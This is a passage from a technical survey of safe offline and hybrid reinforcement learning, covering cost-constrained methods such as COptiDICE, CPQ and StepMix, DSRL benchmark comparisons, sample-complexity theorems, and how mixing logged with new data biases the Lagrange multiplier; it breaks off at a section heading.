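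Lee and colleagues found that policies produced by this plain version often exceeded the cost limit when run. They explain that errors in cost estimates do more damage than errors in reward estimates because reward estimates only have to rank actions correctly, while cost estimates have to be accurate in absolute terms. Adding 5 to every reward estimate doesn't change the ranking, but subtracting 5 from every cost estimate would make a policy with a true cost of 28 appear to meet a limit of 25.

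COptiDICE therefore constrains a deliberately high estimate of the cost. It gives the logged transitions a second set of weights, chosen to make the estimated cost as large as possible. The reweighted log must stay within a distance ε of the original and still satisfy the condition on arrivals. Setting ε to 0 gives the plain estimate, and a larger ε makes the policy more conservative.

Lee and colleagues first tested this on 10,000 small random problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the behaviour policy's cost was 0.09, methods that stayed close to the log met the limit better than one that fitted a model of the environment to the log and relied on it. When it was 0.11, staying close to the log made it harder to meet the limit, because the methods were imitating a policy that broke it. Only COptiDICE with the high cost estimate generally met the limit, though it lost some reward when the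 log was very small.

The next experiments used logs for simulated robots that mixed low-reward, low-cost trajectories with high-reward, high-cost ones. In the main tests, 80% of the trajectories satisfied the constraint, but plain COptiDICE still broke the cost limit frequently. The version with the high cost estimate was more reliable and earned clearly more reward than imitating the log. Further tests on a walking robot reduced the share of constraint-satisfying trajectories to 50% and then to 20%. Reward and cost rose for every method, and the plain version broke the limit severely when most of the log was unsafe. The version with the high cost estimate held up better. These results are averages over only five runs, but they show that caution about unfamiliar actions does not replace caution about cost, because the familiar actions are often dangerous when 80% of the logged trajectories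 are unsafe.

### Testing a policy before running it

High-confidence off-policy evaluation computes an upper bound on a new policy's cost, which the true cost should exceed with a probability of at most, say, 5%. The operator runs the policy only if the bound is within the limit, so a policy that fails this test does no harm. The test does not help the agent learn its task faster, and it may slow learning by rejecting policies that were actually safe.

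An engineer can compute the bound with the bootstrap by drawing many new datasets at random from the log, with replacement, estimating the policy's cost on each and taking the 95th percentile. Lee and colleagues decided against this during training because each dataset needs its own full evaluation, but the extra computation matters much less for a single test before deployment. A more serious weakness is that the bootstrap can miss rare harm. If the log of the accelerating car contains no crash, no dataset drawn from it contains one either, and the upper bound is 0.

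A bound based on the largest possible weight avoids this failure. With 1,000 crash-free trajectories, the formula used for the yard shortcut gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the logged policy's crash rate. No trajectory has a weight above 357, so the bound on the new policy's crash rate is 357 × 0.3% ≈ 107%, which is uninformative because a crash rate can't exceed 100%. Lowering the bound to 10% would take about 10,700 crash-free logged trajectories. Running the new policy for 29 episodes without a crash would give the same bound, but those episodes would risk crashes.

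The upper cost estimate in COptiDICE is based on CoinDICE, a 2020 method for computing confidence bounds. CoinDICE derives ε from the confidence level and the size of the log. For 95% confidence and N samples, ε is 3.84 / N, so the bound tightens as the log grows. The confidence guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds only as N becomes very large. COptiDICE instead tunes ε, so its upper estimate has no particular confidence level.

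Testing many policies on the same log also weakens the guarantee. If an engineer tests 20 unsafe policies and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The problem is worse for a policy trained on that log, because training searches through a great many candidates for one whose estimated cost is low. The engineer should therefore set aside part of the log for the final test and use it on very few policies.

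### How training finds the critic's mistakes

Optimizing a policy against a cost critic can lead to unsafe actions even if the critic's errors average zero. Suppose a state has ten unlogged actions, all with a true cost of 30 against a limit of 25, and the critic's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 5. Each prediction has about a 16% chance of falling below 25, but the chance that at least one does is 82%, and the lowest of the ten averages about 22. A policy optimized to choose rewarding actions with predicted costs below 25 will therefore usually have one available, and taking it will break the limit.

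As Xu and colleagues point out, nothing in a fixed log corrects this mistake. The Lagrange multiplier, λ, adds to the problem. If its update uses a predicted cost of 22, which is 3 below the limit, λ falls and training gives even more weight to reward.

The same bias affects reward critics, which tend to overestimate the value of the actions that the policy selects. To counter this, many algorithms train two reward critics and use the lower prediction. Xu and colleagues do not do this for cost, because using the lower of two cost predictions would make the underestimate worse. Using the higher one would be cautious, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* does so for its critic of future violations. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the lower of two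 cost predictions in its training targets. This seems a mistake in principle, although other parts of the method keep the policy close to logged behaviour.

### Pessimism and its price

Pessimistic methods replace the critic's estimate for an unlogged action with a deliberately bad value. Penalising the policy for differing from the behaviour policy also discourages unlogged actions, but Xu and colleagues show that this can conflict with the cost limit. If half of the log comes from an unsafe policy, a policy that matches the log takes unsafe actions too. Deleting the unsafe half would remove the conflict, but also many of the most rewarding transitions, some of which could be part of a safe trajectory.

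Their method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), raises the predicted cost of unlogged actions instead. It first trains a generative neural network on the actions in the log. When the policy proposes an action that is unusual by this network's standards, CPQ flags it. The cost critic then minimises

average of (Q_C(s, a) − target)² over the log − α × average of Q_C(s, a) over flagged actions

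The first term is the ordinary Bellman error. The second has a minus sign, so minimising the expression raises the predicted cost of flagged actions. CPQ automatically adjusts α to bring their average predicted cost up to 1.5 times the limit.

Setting the derivative of this loss to 0 shows how large the push is in a single update:

Q_C(s, a) = target + (α/2) × ν(a | s) / β(a | s)

where ν is the distribution of flagged actions. Suppose α is 0.4 and ν gives an action a probability of 0.5. If the log takes that action 1% of the time, its predicted cost rises by 0.2 × 50 = 10. If the log takes it half of the time, the rise is only 0.2. The theorem behind this calculation assumes that every flagged action has some probability in the log. For an action that never occurs there, the ratio is infinite, and CPQ relies on the adjustment of α to keep the prediction reasonable.

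CPQ also filters the update of the reward critic:

target for Q_R(s, a) = r + γ × average of [Q_R(s′, a′) if Q_C(s′, a′) ≤ d, otherwise 0]

Suppose the next state offers a fast action with a predicted reward of 100 and a cost of 40, and a careful one with a reward of 90 and a cost of 20. The cost limit is 25, the policy picks each action half the time, r is 1 and γ is 0.9. An ordinary update gives a target of 1 + 0.9 × 95 = 86.5. The filter counts the fast action's predicted reward as 0 because its cost is over the limit, so the target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 45 = 41.5. The policy then maximises the predicted reward under the same filter. Xu and colleagues first tried using a multiplier to weigh reward against the inflated cost critic, but this did not work well.

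Giving forbidden actions a value of 0 is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, as the method assumes. If every step had a negative reward, such as a charge for fuel, the filter would make a forbidden action look like the best choice.

Their second theorem states that, after enough updates, the policy stays within the cost limit and its predicted reward approaches that of the best safe policy the log supports. However, the proof shows only that the critic's predicted cost is within the limit, so the true cost is guaranteed to be within it only if the critic does not underestimate it. The reward bound includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million when γ is 0.99, so it is too loose to guarantee much about any particular robot.

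Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots, with motor torque as the cost. Each log had two million samples, half from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one with higher reward. CPQ stayed within the cost limit and earned more reward than two existing offline methods that use Lagrange multipliers. Its cost was sometimes well below the limit. They attribute this to the detector wrongly flagging some actions that were in the log, which raised the predicted costs of those actions.

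Pessimism can also reduce reward without a faulty detector. If a harmless shortcut is missing from the log and the cost limit is 25, CPQ pushes the shortcut's predicted cost toward about 37.5, so the policy never takes it. Online training could show that the shortcut is harmless, but the same pessimism may make the agent less likely to try it.

### How often offline methods meet their limits

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) released DSRL, a set of logs that has become the standard test, in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It contains more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated robot and driving tasks. They trained agents under a range of cost limits, pooled the trajectories and removed many near-duplicates. They score a policy by dividing its average cost by the limit, and a score of up to 1 counts as safe.

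The published results cover 23 of the tasks in detail, averaged over three cost limits. CPQ met the limit on 11 tasks and COptiDICE on 7. Imitating only the logged trajectories that stayed within the limit worked on 19, though usually with less reward than more complex methods earned. Imitation has an advantage here because it doesn't require predicting the cost of actions that are missing from the logged data.

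CPQ was unsafe on some tasks and too cautious on others. On one button-pressing task, its cost was 12.5 times the limit. On the driving tasks, its cost was only 5% of the limit, but its average reward was −0.06 on a scale where 0 is the lowest return recorded for the task. Liu and colleagues attribute both failures to errors in the critic's cost estimates. An underestimate nearly removes the penalty, so the policy acts unsafely, while an overestimate leads the policy to do almost nothing.

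Liu and colleagues also varied the logs, and most methods had lower costs when they trained on more of the data. In another test, they relabelled some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and very rewarding. Pessimism about unlogged actions does not protect against false records of logged actions, and CPQ lost much of its reward on one group of tasks while its cost rose.

Three more recent comparisons use DSRL, and each introduces a new method:

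- O3SRL, from Chemingui and colleagues, combines reward and cost into a single reward, r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d), and trains an ordinary offline algorithm on it. It chooses λ from five fixed values according to earlier results. This avoids a separate off-policy evaluation in every round, whose errors could build up.
- QPT, from Hu and colleagues, trains a Transformer to imitate logged trajectories with a given reward and cost. At each step the network proposes several actions, a cost critic discards those that would exceed the remaining cost allowance, and a reward critic chooses among the rest.
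- FOCAL, from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, generates 16 candidate actions similar to those in the log and discards any that its critic links to a future violation. Close to danger, it draws the candidates from a narrower range.

The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit. FISOR is the earlier method designed to avoid all violations.

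| Comparison | Tasks | Cost limit | Imitation of safe trajectories | CPQ | COptiDICE | FISOR | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 23 | average of three | 19 | 11 | 7 | – | – |
| Chemingui and colleagues | 8 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Hu and colleagues | 38 | 10 | 37 | 27 | 14 | 33 | 38 |
| *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* | 26 | 5 or 10 | – | 12 | 2 | 26 | 26 |

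Each new method stayed within the limit on every task in its own comparison, which no method had done in 2023. Much of the improvement is probably because all three keep the policy close to logged behaviour, so their critics mostly have to evaluate actions that resemble recorded ones. Some of the new methods also achieve considerably higher rewards than FISOR. On the eight tasks with simple simulated robots, FOCAL averaged a reward of 0.54, compared with 0.39 for FISOR.

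There are good reasons to discount the perfect scores. The older methods' results vary widely depending on who runs them. On a task with a rolling ball and a limit of 5, CPQ's cost was 2.2 times the limit in the comparison by Chemingui and colleagues and 13.7 times in the one with FOCAL. A research group also has more reason to tune its own method than its competitors'.

An average cost below the limit can also hide unsafe policies. On a drone-flying task, O3SRL's average cost over three training runs was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs cannot be negative, those figures are possible only if two runs had almost no cost and the third had about twice the permitted cost. FOCAL's result on one navigation task, 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10, implies a similar split. An operator who trained and deployed one policy would have had a one-in-three chance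 of getting the unsafe one.

Finally, in their comparison, Hu and colleagues chose each method's configuration using information that a log does not contain. They ran the configurations in a simulator, where a policy harms nobody, and selected the one with the highest reward among those whose measured cost was within the limit. An operator with a real robot and only a log would have to choose between configurations by off-policy evaluation, or run them and accept any harm they caused.

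## How much online exploration a log can save

Pessimism stops an agent from trying actions that are missing from the log, even harmless and useful ones. An agent that may also act in the world can fill these gaps by exploring, and it needs to explore less if the log is good. Theorems on hybrid reinforcement learning, which combines a log with new online data, quantify this reduction. But most of them express it in episodes or lost reward, and they don't limit the harm that the remaining exploration may cause.

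### Sample complexity and regret

Sample complexity is the number of episodes an algorithm needs before it can, with high probability, return a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. Regret is the total reward lost along the way. If π* is the best policy and the agent runs π_1, …, π_K in K episodes,

regret = Σ (R(π*) − R(π_k)), summed over k = 1, …, K

Suppose the best policy earns 100 per episode. An agent that explores for 200 episodes at an average of 50 and then follows the best policy has a regret of 10,000. An agent that earns 95 in each of 200 episodes has a regret of 1,000, but it hasn't found the best policy, and its regret keeps growing by 5 per episode.

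Suppose an environment has S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) cites the known result that the best online algorithms need about H³SA/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of optimal, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving ε takes four times as many episodes, because the error of an average over n samples shrinks like 1/√n. The best achievable regret over K episodes grows like √(H³SAK), so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as K grows.

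Neither measure accounts for harm. Regret increases when an agent takes a harmless detour that earns little reward, but it may not increase when the agent injures someone on a high-reward trip.

### Covered and uncovered parts

The ordinary concentrability coefficient is infinite if the best policy ever visits a state-action pair that the log lacks, however rarely. For an agent that can explore, this is too severe. Li, Zhan and colleagues therefore split the pairs into a part that the log covers and a part that it may miss. The best policy may spend a fraction σ of its steps in the missed part, and C(σ) is the concentrability coefficient of the best policy on the rest. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best if

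logged + online episodes ≥ H³S × C(σ) / ε²

online episodes ≥ H³SA × min(Hσ, 1) / ε²

again ignoring constants and logarithms. The product Hσ is the average number of uncovered steps in an episode of the best policy. If a delivery takes 100 steps and the best policy takes one uncovered step every ten deliveries, Hσ is 0.1, and the second requirement is a tenth of what online learning alone would need. If the best policy takes one uncovered step in every delivery, the saving is gone, although the log still covers 99% of its steps.

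The algorithm does not use σ, and its guarantee holds for whichever σ gives the best result, so nobody has to know the split in advance. The algorithm uses a third of its online episodes to estimate how often different policies would visit each pair, another third to imitate the log, and the last third to explore what the log lacks. A pessimistic offline method then trains the final policy on the online data and half of the log. It leaves out the other half, which was already used to choose the exploration, because reusing it would complicate the statistical analysis.

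The algorithm needs no reward information until it has collected all its data, which is convenient if the same data will be used for several tasks. This is worrying for safety, because an agent that ignores rewards while exploring would also ignore costs.

### Which gaps are worth filling

A gap in the log matters less if only bad policies go there. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, build this into a measure that they call offline-to-online concentrability. Their theory covers linear environments, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. With finitely many states and actions, the uncertainty about a policy at a given step of the episode is

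u(π) = Σ d^π(s, a)² / (n(s, a) + m(s, a)), summed over all pairs

where d^π(s, a) is the probability that π visits the pair at that step, n is the number of visits in the log and m is the expected number in T online episodes. The coefficient is then

the largest value, over all policies π, of u(π) / max(R(π*) − R(π), ε)²

under the exploration plan that makes this largest value as small as possible. The denominator reflects how precisely the agent must evaluate each policy. With ε = 0.01, a policy that loses 0.5 can tolerate 2,500 times as much uncertainty as a nearly perfect one, since (0.5 / 0.01)² = 2,500.

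The required number of online episodes is the smallest T that brings the coefficient below a set threshold. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that, for some environments and logs, no algorithm can succeed with fewer. Their own algorithm, FTPedel, matches this minimum up to factors of H and logarithms, plus a term that grows like 1/ε^(8/5). It repeatedly explores where the log has little data and the remaining policies might go, then discards policies that are clearly too poor. Even with a useless log, it needs hardly more episodes than the best comparable online method. But it must enumerate a set of policies that grows exponentially with d and H, so it is practical only for the smallest problems.

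### An example that needs both sources

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano's example has two decisions per episode. With ε = 0.01, one of the three opening actions earns a reward of 1 and leads to a common state with probability 0.9 and to a rare state with probability 0.1. The other two earn nothing, and each leads to one of the two states for certain.

In the common state, one action earns 0.56 on average and the other two earn 0.5. In the rare state, either the first or the second action earns 0.5 on average, and the other two actions earn 0. The log has plenty of data on every action in both states except the first two in the rare state, where the logged policy always took the third.

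- With the log alone, the agent has to guess in the rare state. A coin toss is wrong half the time and then costs 0.5, for an average loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. That is more than the permitted 0.01.
- With online data alone, the agent has to distinguish 0.56 from 0.5 in the common state. The number of noisy samples this takes is proportional to 1/0.06², or about 280. The difference is 6ε, so the number grows like 1/ε² as ε shrinks.
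- With both, the log settles the common state. The agent deliberately goes to the rare state and tries the two missing actions. If the right one pays 1 half the time, ten attempts miss it with a probability of only about 0.1%.

FTPedel's guarantee requires more than ten attempts per action because it includes the attempts needed to learn how to explore. It still replaces 1/ε² with 1/ε^(8/5), which is about six times smaller at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

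The saving depends on leaving the logged episodes out of the episode count. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano contrast this with a 2021 result by Xie and colleagues, in which the agent could run the logging policy itself but those episodes counted toward the total. In the worst case, no combination of logging-policy episodes and online exploration needed fewer episodes than the better of the two used alone.

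As with the harmless and lethal shortcuts, only a trial can show which of the two missing actions is right. Here the wrong action earns no reward, but if it could injure someone, a strict safety rule would forbid the trial.

The situations missing from a log are often dangerous, because careful people avoid them. A log can therefore reduce the number of online episodes an agent needs but increase the total number of violations. Suppose online learning takes 10,000 episodes and causes a violation in 1% of them, or 100 in total. If a log cuts the number of episodes to 1,600 but concentrates them in situations where violations occur 10% of the time, the total rises to 160.

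### The price of proof

FTPedel explores more than is needed to find a good policy, because it must also show that the policy is good. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano illustrate the difference with a choice among A actions. The log contains many samples of the best action, which earns 1, and none of the others, which each earn 1 − 3ε. A pessimistic agent picks the best action at once, but to guarantee that no other action is better, it must sample each of the others a number of times proportional to 1/ε².

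They call the guaranteed version verifiable learning. The guarantee explains why their coefficient involves all policies, whereas offline theorems often require coverage of only the best one. Li, Zhan and colleagues object that covering all policies is a strong requirement and that the analysis shows no gain for finite environments. The three-state example is finite and does show a gain, although the theorem Li, Zhan and colleagues prove gives a more general saving.

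An operator who cares mainly about safety often doesn't need to prove that the logged action earns the highest reward. That proof requires experiments with all the other actions, but data on the logged action alone can show that it stays within a safety limit. Accepting a good policy without proof that it is the best therefore avoids much of the riskiest exploration.

### When a log of good behaviour doesn't help

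*Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the two sources more simply. Its algorithm pools the log with all online data and estimates the value of every policy, with a margin of error. In each episode it runs the policy with the highest upper estimate (optimism), and at the end it returns the policy with the highest lower estimate (pessimism).

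With N₀ logged and N₁ online episodes, the final policy falls short of the best by about

1 / √(N₀/C + N₁)

where C measures how much harder it is to evaluate the best policy from the log than to evaluate the behaviour policy. The log is therefore worth N₀/C online episodes. With N₀ = 10,000, C = 10 and N₁ = 1,000, the agent does as well as an online learner with 2,000 episodes. If C is as large as N₀, the whole log is worth one episode.

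The regret has a similar form, N₁ / √(N₀/C′ + N₁), but C′ concerns the policies that are noticeably worse than the best. A log of perfect behaviour may contain nothing about them. The agent then still has to try them to establish that they are worse, so its regret is about the same as without a log. A log of varied, mediocre behaviour can save much more. The proportional saving shrinks as the number of online episodes grows. If N₀/C′ is 1,000, the log cuts the regret bound by 29% after 1,000 online episodes and by 0.5% after 100,000.

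Huang and colleagues tested this on a small random environment with five states, ten actions and three steps per episode. With a log of optimal behaviour, the hybrid agent had slightly higher regret than an agent with no log. They explain that it favoured actions that were rare in the log, which here were the bad ones. They measured lost reward, not harm, but the mechanism is a safety concern because an optimistic agent given a log of exemplary driving would most favour the actions that good drivers never took.

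In 2024, Tan and Xu used the split into covered and uncovered parts to bound the regret of their algorithm DISC-GOLF, which works with general function approximation, such as neural networks. Huang and colleagues quote the bound and argue that its two coefficients are hard to compute. For a fixed split, the part of the bound that depends on the log grows in proportion to N₁, so the bound is most useful when the online run is short compared with the log.

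| Algorithm | Main assumptions | Bound, without constants and logarithms | With poor coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTPedel | linear environment; exploration can reach every feature direction | minimum online episodes for coverage, plus a term in 1/ε^(8/5) | close to the best online bound |
| Reward-agnostic fine-tuning | finite states and actions; independent logged episodes | H³SA × min(Hσ, 1)/ε² online episodes, if the log is large enough | online rate once Hσ reaches 1 |
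| DISC-GOLF | general function approximation; covered and uncovered parts | regret N₁√(C_off/N₀) + √(C_on N₁) | moving pairs to the online part lowers C_off but raises C_on |
| Unified hybrid algorithm | valid error margins that shrink fast enough with data | shortfall 1/√(N₀/C + N₁); regret N₁/√(N₀/C′ + N₁) | online rate |

None of these four theorems includes a safety constraint, so the agent may take any action in any state as often as the algorithm requires. The episode counts are therefore not guaranteed for an agent whose exploration is restricted, because the plan that achieves them may be forbidden.

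### Results with an explicit cost limit

A cost limit does not necessarily make learning slower. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu and Li (2026) study a CMDP without a log. If the returned policy may exceed the limit by up to ε, their algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, which matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems. They treat the case where no violation is allowed separately. The SAH³/ε² bound is a natural benchmark for a hybrid algorithm, which must use fewer online episodes than this to show that its log was useful.

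*Guardian* (2025) and *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) both combine a log with online data under safety constraints. *Guardian* trains on a changing mixture of the log and a replay buffer, and identifies the shift between the log and the evolving policy as the main theoretical difficulty. *Don't Trade Off Safety* starts from offline training and adds an extension with limited online interaction. When a cautious estimate of the cost is well below the limit, the method improves only reward. When the estimate is close to the limit, on either side, the method combines the updates for reward and cost, and when it is further above, the method only reduces cost. In the extension, online data update the critics that produce this estimate, which can directly improve the safety judgement.

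SOOPER's guarantee for every training episode depends on a fallback policy that is already safe. The analysis of StepMix, an algorithm with a related guarantee for reward, gives the amount of logged data needed to learn such a fallback.

### StepMix and the floor under every episode

Conservative exploration requires an agent to do nearly as well as an existing baseline policy while it learns. Earlier algorithms applied this requirement to the total reward so far, so good episodes could offset a very bad one. For example, if the baseline earns 10 per episode and the agent must average at least 9, the agent can follow the baseline for nine episodes and earn nothing in the tenth, because its total is still 90. This would be hard to justify in a hospital, where each episode might be one patient's treatment.

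Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, instead apply the floor γ to every episode:

with probability at least 1 − δ, R(π_k) ≥ γ for every episode k

The baseline's expected reward must exceed the floor by some margin κ. The rule is equivalent to a cost limit of H − γ if the cost of each step is 1 minus its reward. It therefore limits harm only to the extent that harm lowers the reward.

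Before each episode, StepMix does the following:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from the online data so far, and computes an optimistic policy, the one with the highest upper estimate of reward.
2. It builds H + 1 candidates. Candidate h follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy after that, so candidate H is the baseline and candidate 0 is fully optimistic.
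3. It computes a lower estimate of each candidate's reward, L_h, and finds the smallest h for which L_h is at least γ.
4. If that h is 0, it runs the optimistic policy. If no candidate qualifies, it runs the baseline. Otherwise it mixes candidates h and h − 1.

These two candidates differ only at step h. StepMix takes the optimistic action there with probability

ρ = (L_h − γ) / (L_h − L_(h−1))

and the baseline action otherwise, which puts the lower estimate of the mixture exactly at the floor. Suppose an episode has three steps, the floor is 2.0, and candidates 3, 2, 1 and 0 have lower estimates of 2.3, 2.2, 1.8 and 1.1. Candidate 2 is the most adventurous that qualifies, and ρ = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The agent follows the baseline at the first step, tosses a coin between the two policies at the second, and is optimistic at the third.

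At the start, the agent has so little data that even the baseline's lower estimate is below the floor. It runs the baseline anyway, because the baseline is assumed to be safe. As data accumulate, the lower estimates rise and the optimistic part of the episode grows.

EpsMix, a variant in the same work, randomly picks either the baseline or the optimistic policy before each episode and runs it throughout. It meets the floor only on average over this random choice, so the policy it picks for a given episode may fall below the floor.

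### What the floor permits

Sridharan and Yoo's strict learner could get stuck in its initial safe set forever, but StepMix can leave its baseline because of the margin κ and the bounded reward. Suppose the baseline's lower estimate is 9.5, the floor is 9, and the next candidate's lower estimate is 0 because the agent knows nothing about the new action. Then ρ = 0.5 / 9.5, so the agent can take the new action about 5% of the time without bringing the expected reward below 9, however bad the action is.

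That rule is sound if the worst outcome is a wasted episode. If the action could wreck the robot, the guarantee permits a 5% chance of wrecking it. A floor on expected reward does not ensure that a robot suffers no damage while it learns to walk, though Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that a floor on every episode could. An operator would need a chance constraint, or a damage penalty large enough to dominate the expected reward.

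The regret of StepMix over K episodes is at most about

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SA × Δ × (1/κ² + S/κ)

where Δ is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the baseline. The first term is the best possible rate with no constraint at all. The price of the floor is in the last term, which does not grow with K apart from logarithms. For two earlier algorithms that handle general cost limits, OptPess-LP and DOPE, the factor 1/κ multiplies the term that grows with K.

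Li, Huang and colleagues compare their extra term with a lower bound for the weaker rule on running totals, which contains 1/(κ(κ + Δ)) where theirs has 1/κ². They call the difference a constant factor. The factor, 1 + Δ/κ, is constant in K, but it is 11 when the baseline loses Δ = 1 and the margin κ is 0.1. The bound on how many episodes pass before the agent can be fully optimistic also contains the factor 4608 × e²⁶, or about 9 × 10¹⁴, so the theorem shows how the extra term scales but gives no useful estimate of its size.

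### Learning the baseline from a log

Often no safe policy is available to give the agent, but there is a log from people or software whose behaviour was acceptable. Li, Huang and colleagues assume that the unknown policy behind the log, β, has an expected reward above the floor. They learn a baseline from n logged episodes using VI-LCB, a pessimistic offline method. Working backwards from the last step, VI-LCB estimates the value of each action and subtracts a penalty proportional to H/√(number of logged visits). It then picks the action with the highest value after the penalty.

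With high probability, the learned policy is worse than β by at most

2cι × √(H⁵SA / n)

where c is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified and ι is a logarithmic factor. To keep half of the original margin, this loss must be at most (R(β) − γ)/2, which gives

n ≥ 16c²ι² × H⁵SA / (R(β) − γ)²

The required log size does not depend on the concentrability coefficient, because the method only has to match the policy that produced the log, and the log covers that policy by construction. Halving the margin by which the logged behaviour exceeds the floor quadruples the required log size, which becomes almost unlimited when the behaviour only just meets the floor.

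The guarantee still holds when the baseline is learned rather than known, because StepMix only needs the baseline's reward to be above the floor and never uses its exact value. Li, Huang and colleagues allow a failure probability of δ/2 for each of the two stages, offline and online. With δ = 5%, both succeed with a probability of at least 0.975², which is just over 95%. The smaller margin makes the 1/κ² in the regret bound four times as large as it would be if the agent could use β itself.

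In the experiments, which used five states, five actions and three steps per episode, StepMix and EpsMix never broke the floor when they had a known baseline. An unconstrained online algorithm broke it in early episodes. The tests with learned baselines used logs of 5,000 and 8,000 episodes and a floor of 2.2, and learning the baseline from the log made little difference to performance. These logs were far smaller than the theorem requires. The highest possible reward is 3, so the margin is at most 0.8. With c = 1 and δ = 5%, the formula gives a requirement of about 9.7 million episodes.

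The larger log gave a better starting policy and faster learning, but it also came from a better behaviour policy, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of quality.

StepMix uses the log only to obtain its baseline, which gives the agent an acceptable way to begin. Its online dataset starts empty, and it estimates every transition probability from new episodes, even for transitions that the log recorded thousands of times. FTPedel and the unified algorithm use the same kind of data to reduce online exploration, which StepMix does not attempt.

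## Mixing logged and new samples in one update

StepMix stops using its logged data once it has a baseline policy. Many practical algorithms instead keep the logged data and combine it with new samples at every update. A safe agent updates its critics, its policy and its Lagrange multiplier. A mixture that helps the critics learn faster can make the multiplier's updates badly wrong, because those updates should use the current policy's cost and the log records the cost of a different policy.

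### Half of every batch from the log

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, asked whether an ordinary replay algorithm could use a log without offline training first. Their method, RLPD, starts with an untrained policy and runs it in the environment. For each update, it draws half of the batch from the log and half from the replay buffer, so a batch of 256 transitions has 128 from each, regardless of the log's size.

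The obvious alternative is to load the log into the replay buffer at the start and sample uniformly from the whole buffer. The log's share of each batch then depends on its size and the number of online steps. A log of 1,000,000 transitions makes up 99% of each batch after 10,000 online steps and half after 1,000,000. A log of 5,000 transitions makes up a third of each batch after 10,000 steps and only 0.5% after 1,000,000.

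When Ball and colleagues loaded a large log of mediocre walking into the buffer, the agent improved quickly at first but then struggled, probably because it trained on too little of its own recent behaviour. With a few human demonstrations of a robot hand spinning a pen, drawing a fixed half of each batch from the log worked better than loading the log into the buffer, because it kept successful examples common in the batches.

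With a shared buffer, the log's share falls over time at a rate nobody chose. *Guardian* changes the mixture deliberately. Ball and colleagues tried several fixed shares and found that the exact value mattered little. A 25% share gave slightly better final results on one walking task but made learning slower and more variable on tasks with rare rewards. They judged 50% the best compromise.

Equal batches alone were not enough, because the reward critic sometimes gave unfamiliar actions absurdly high values. RLPD therefore uses layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers entering the critic's last layer to a fixed size. The prediction then satisfies

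|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the size of the last layer's weights. In a test with only 22 human demonstrations, spread over three hand-manipulation tasks, the agent made no progress on any task without this step. With it, the agent did better than earlier methods had.

The bound is much less useful for a cost critic, because the dangerous errors are underestimates, and a predicted cost of 0 for a lethal action is well within the bound. Ball and colleagues chose layer normalisation partly because, unlike pessimism, it does not discourage the agent from trying unfamiliar actions, which makes sense if a failed attempt only wastes time.

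On 21 simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier results. It matched methods pretrained on the log after only about 10,000 online steps, and on a door-opening task it scored 2.5 times the previous best. These results concern learning speed, since the experiments had no safety costs. RLPD's first episodes come from an untrained policy, so there is no reason to expect the log to make them safer.

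### How a mixture hides a violation

Suppose a car has one chance to overtake in each episode. Overtaking has a cost of 50 and staying behind has a cost of 0. The drivers in the log overtook in 10% of episodes, so their average cost was 5. The current policy overtakes in 60%, so its average cost is 30, above the limit of 20.

An equal mixture of logged and new episodes has an average cost of 17.5, which appears to be within the limit. With a step size of 0.02, the multiplier falls by 0.05, when it should have risen by 0.2. Training then puts less weight on cost, and the policy overtakes more often.

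This continues until the average of the mixture reaches the limit. If the log makes up a share w of the batch, that happens when the current policy's cost is

C = (20 − 5w) / (1 − w)

| Log's share of the batch | Average cost in the batch when the true cost is 30 | True cost at which the multiplier stops changing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 20 |
| 25% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 40% | 20 | 30 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 35 |
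| 75% | 11.25 | 65 |

With equal shares, the effective limit is 35 instead of 20. If the log's share is 75%, the effective limit is 65, which is more than the policy could incur, so the multiplier would fall to 0 and the car would be free to overtake every time. Gradually reducing the log's share from 50% to 0% lowers the effective limit from 35 to 20. The final policy might then be safe, but only after a long period of violations that a test of the final policy would not reveal.

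A log of accidents causes the opposite error. If every logged episode has a cost of 50, an equal mixture of logged and new episodes has an average cost of at least 25, even when the current policy does no harm. The multiplier then rises without end, and the policy gives up more and more reward for no gain in safety. So the logs with the most information about danger can also make the policy too cautious.

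The simplest remedy is to train the critics on the mixture and update the multiplier from new episodes only. The multiplier should respond to the current policy's constraint violation, which can be estimated directly from new episodes, though the estimate is noisy when the batch is small.

### Correcting the mixture with ratios

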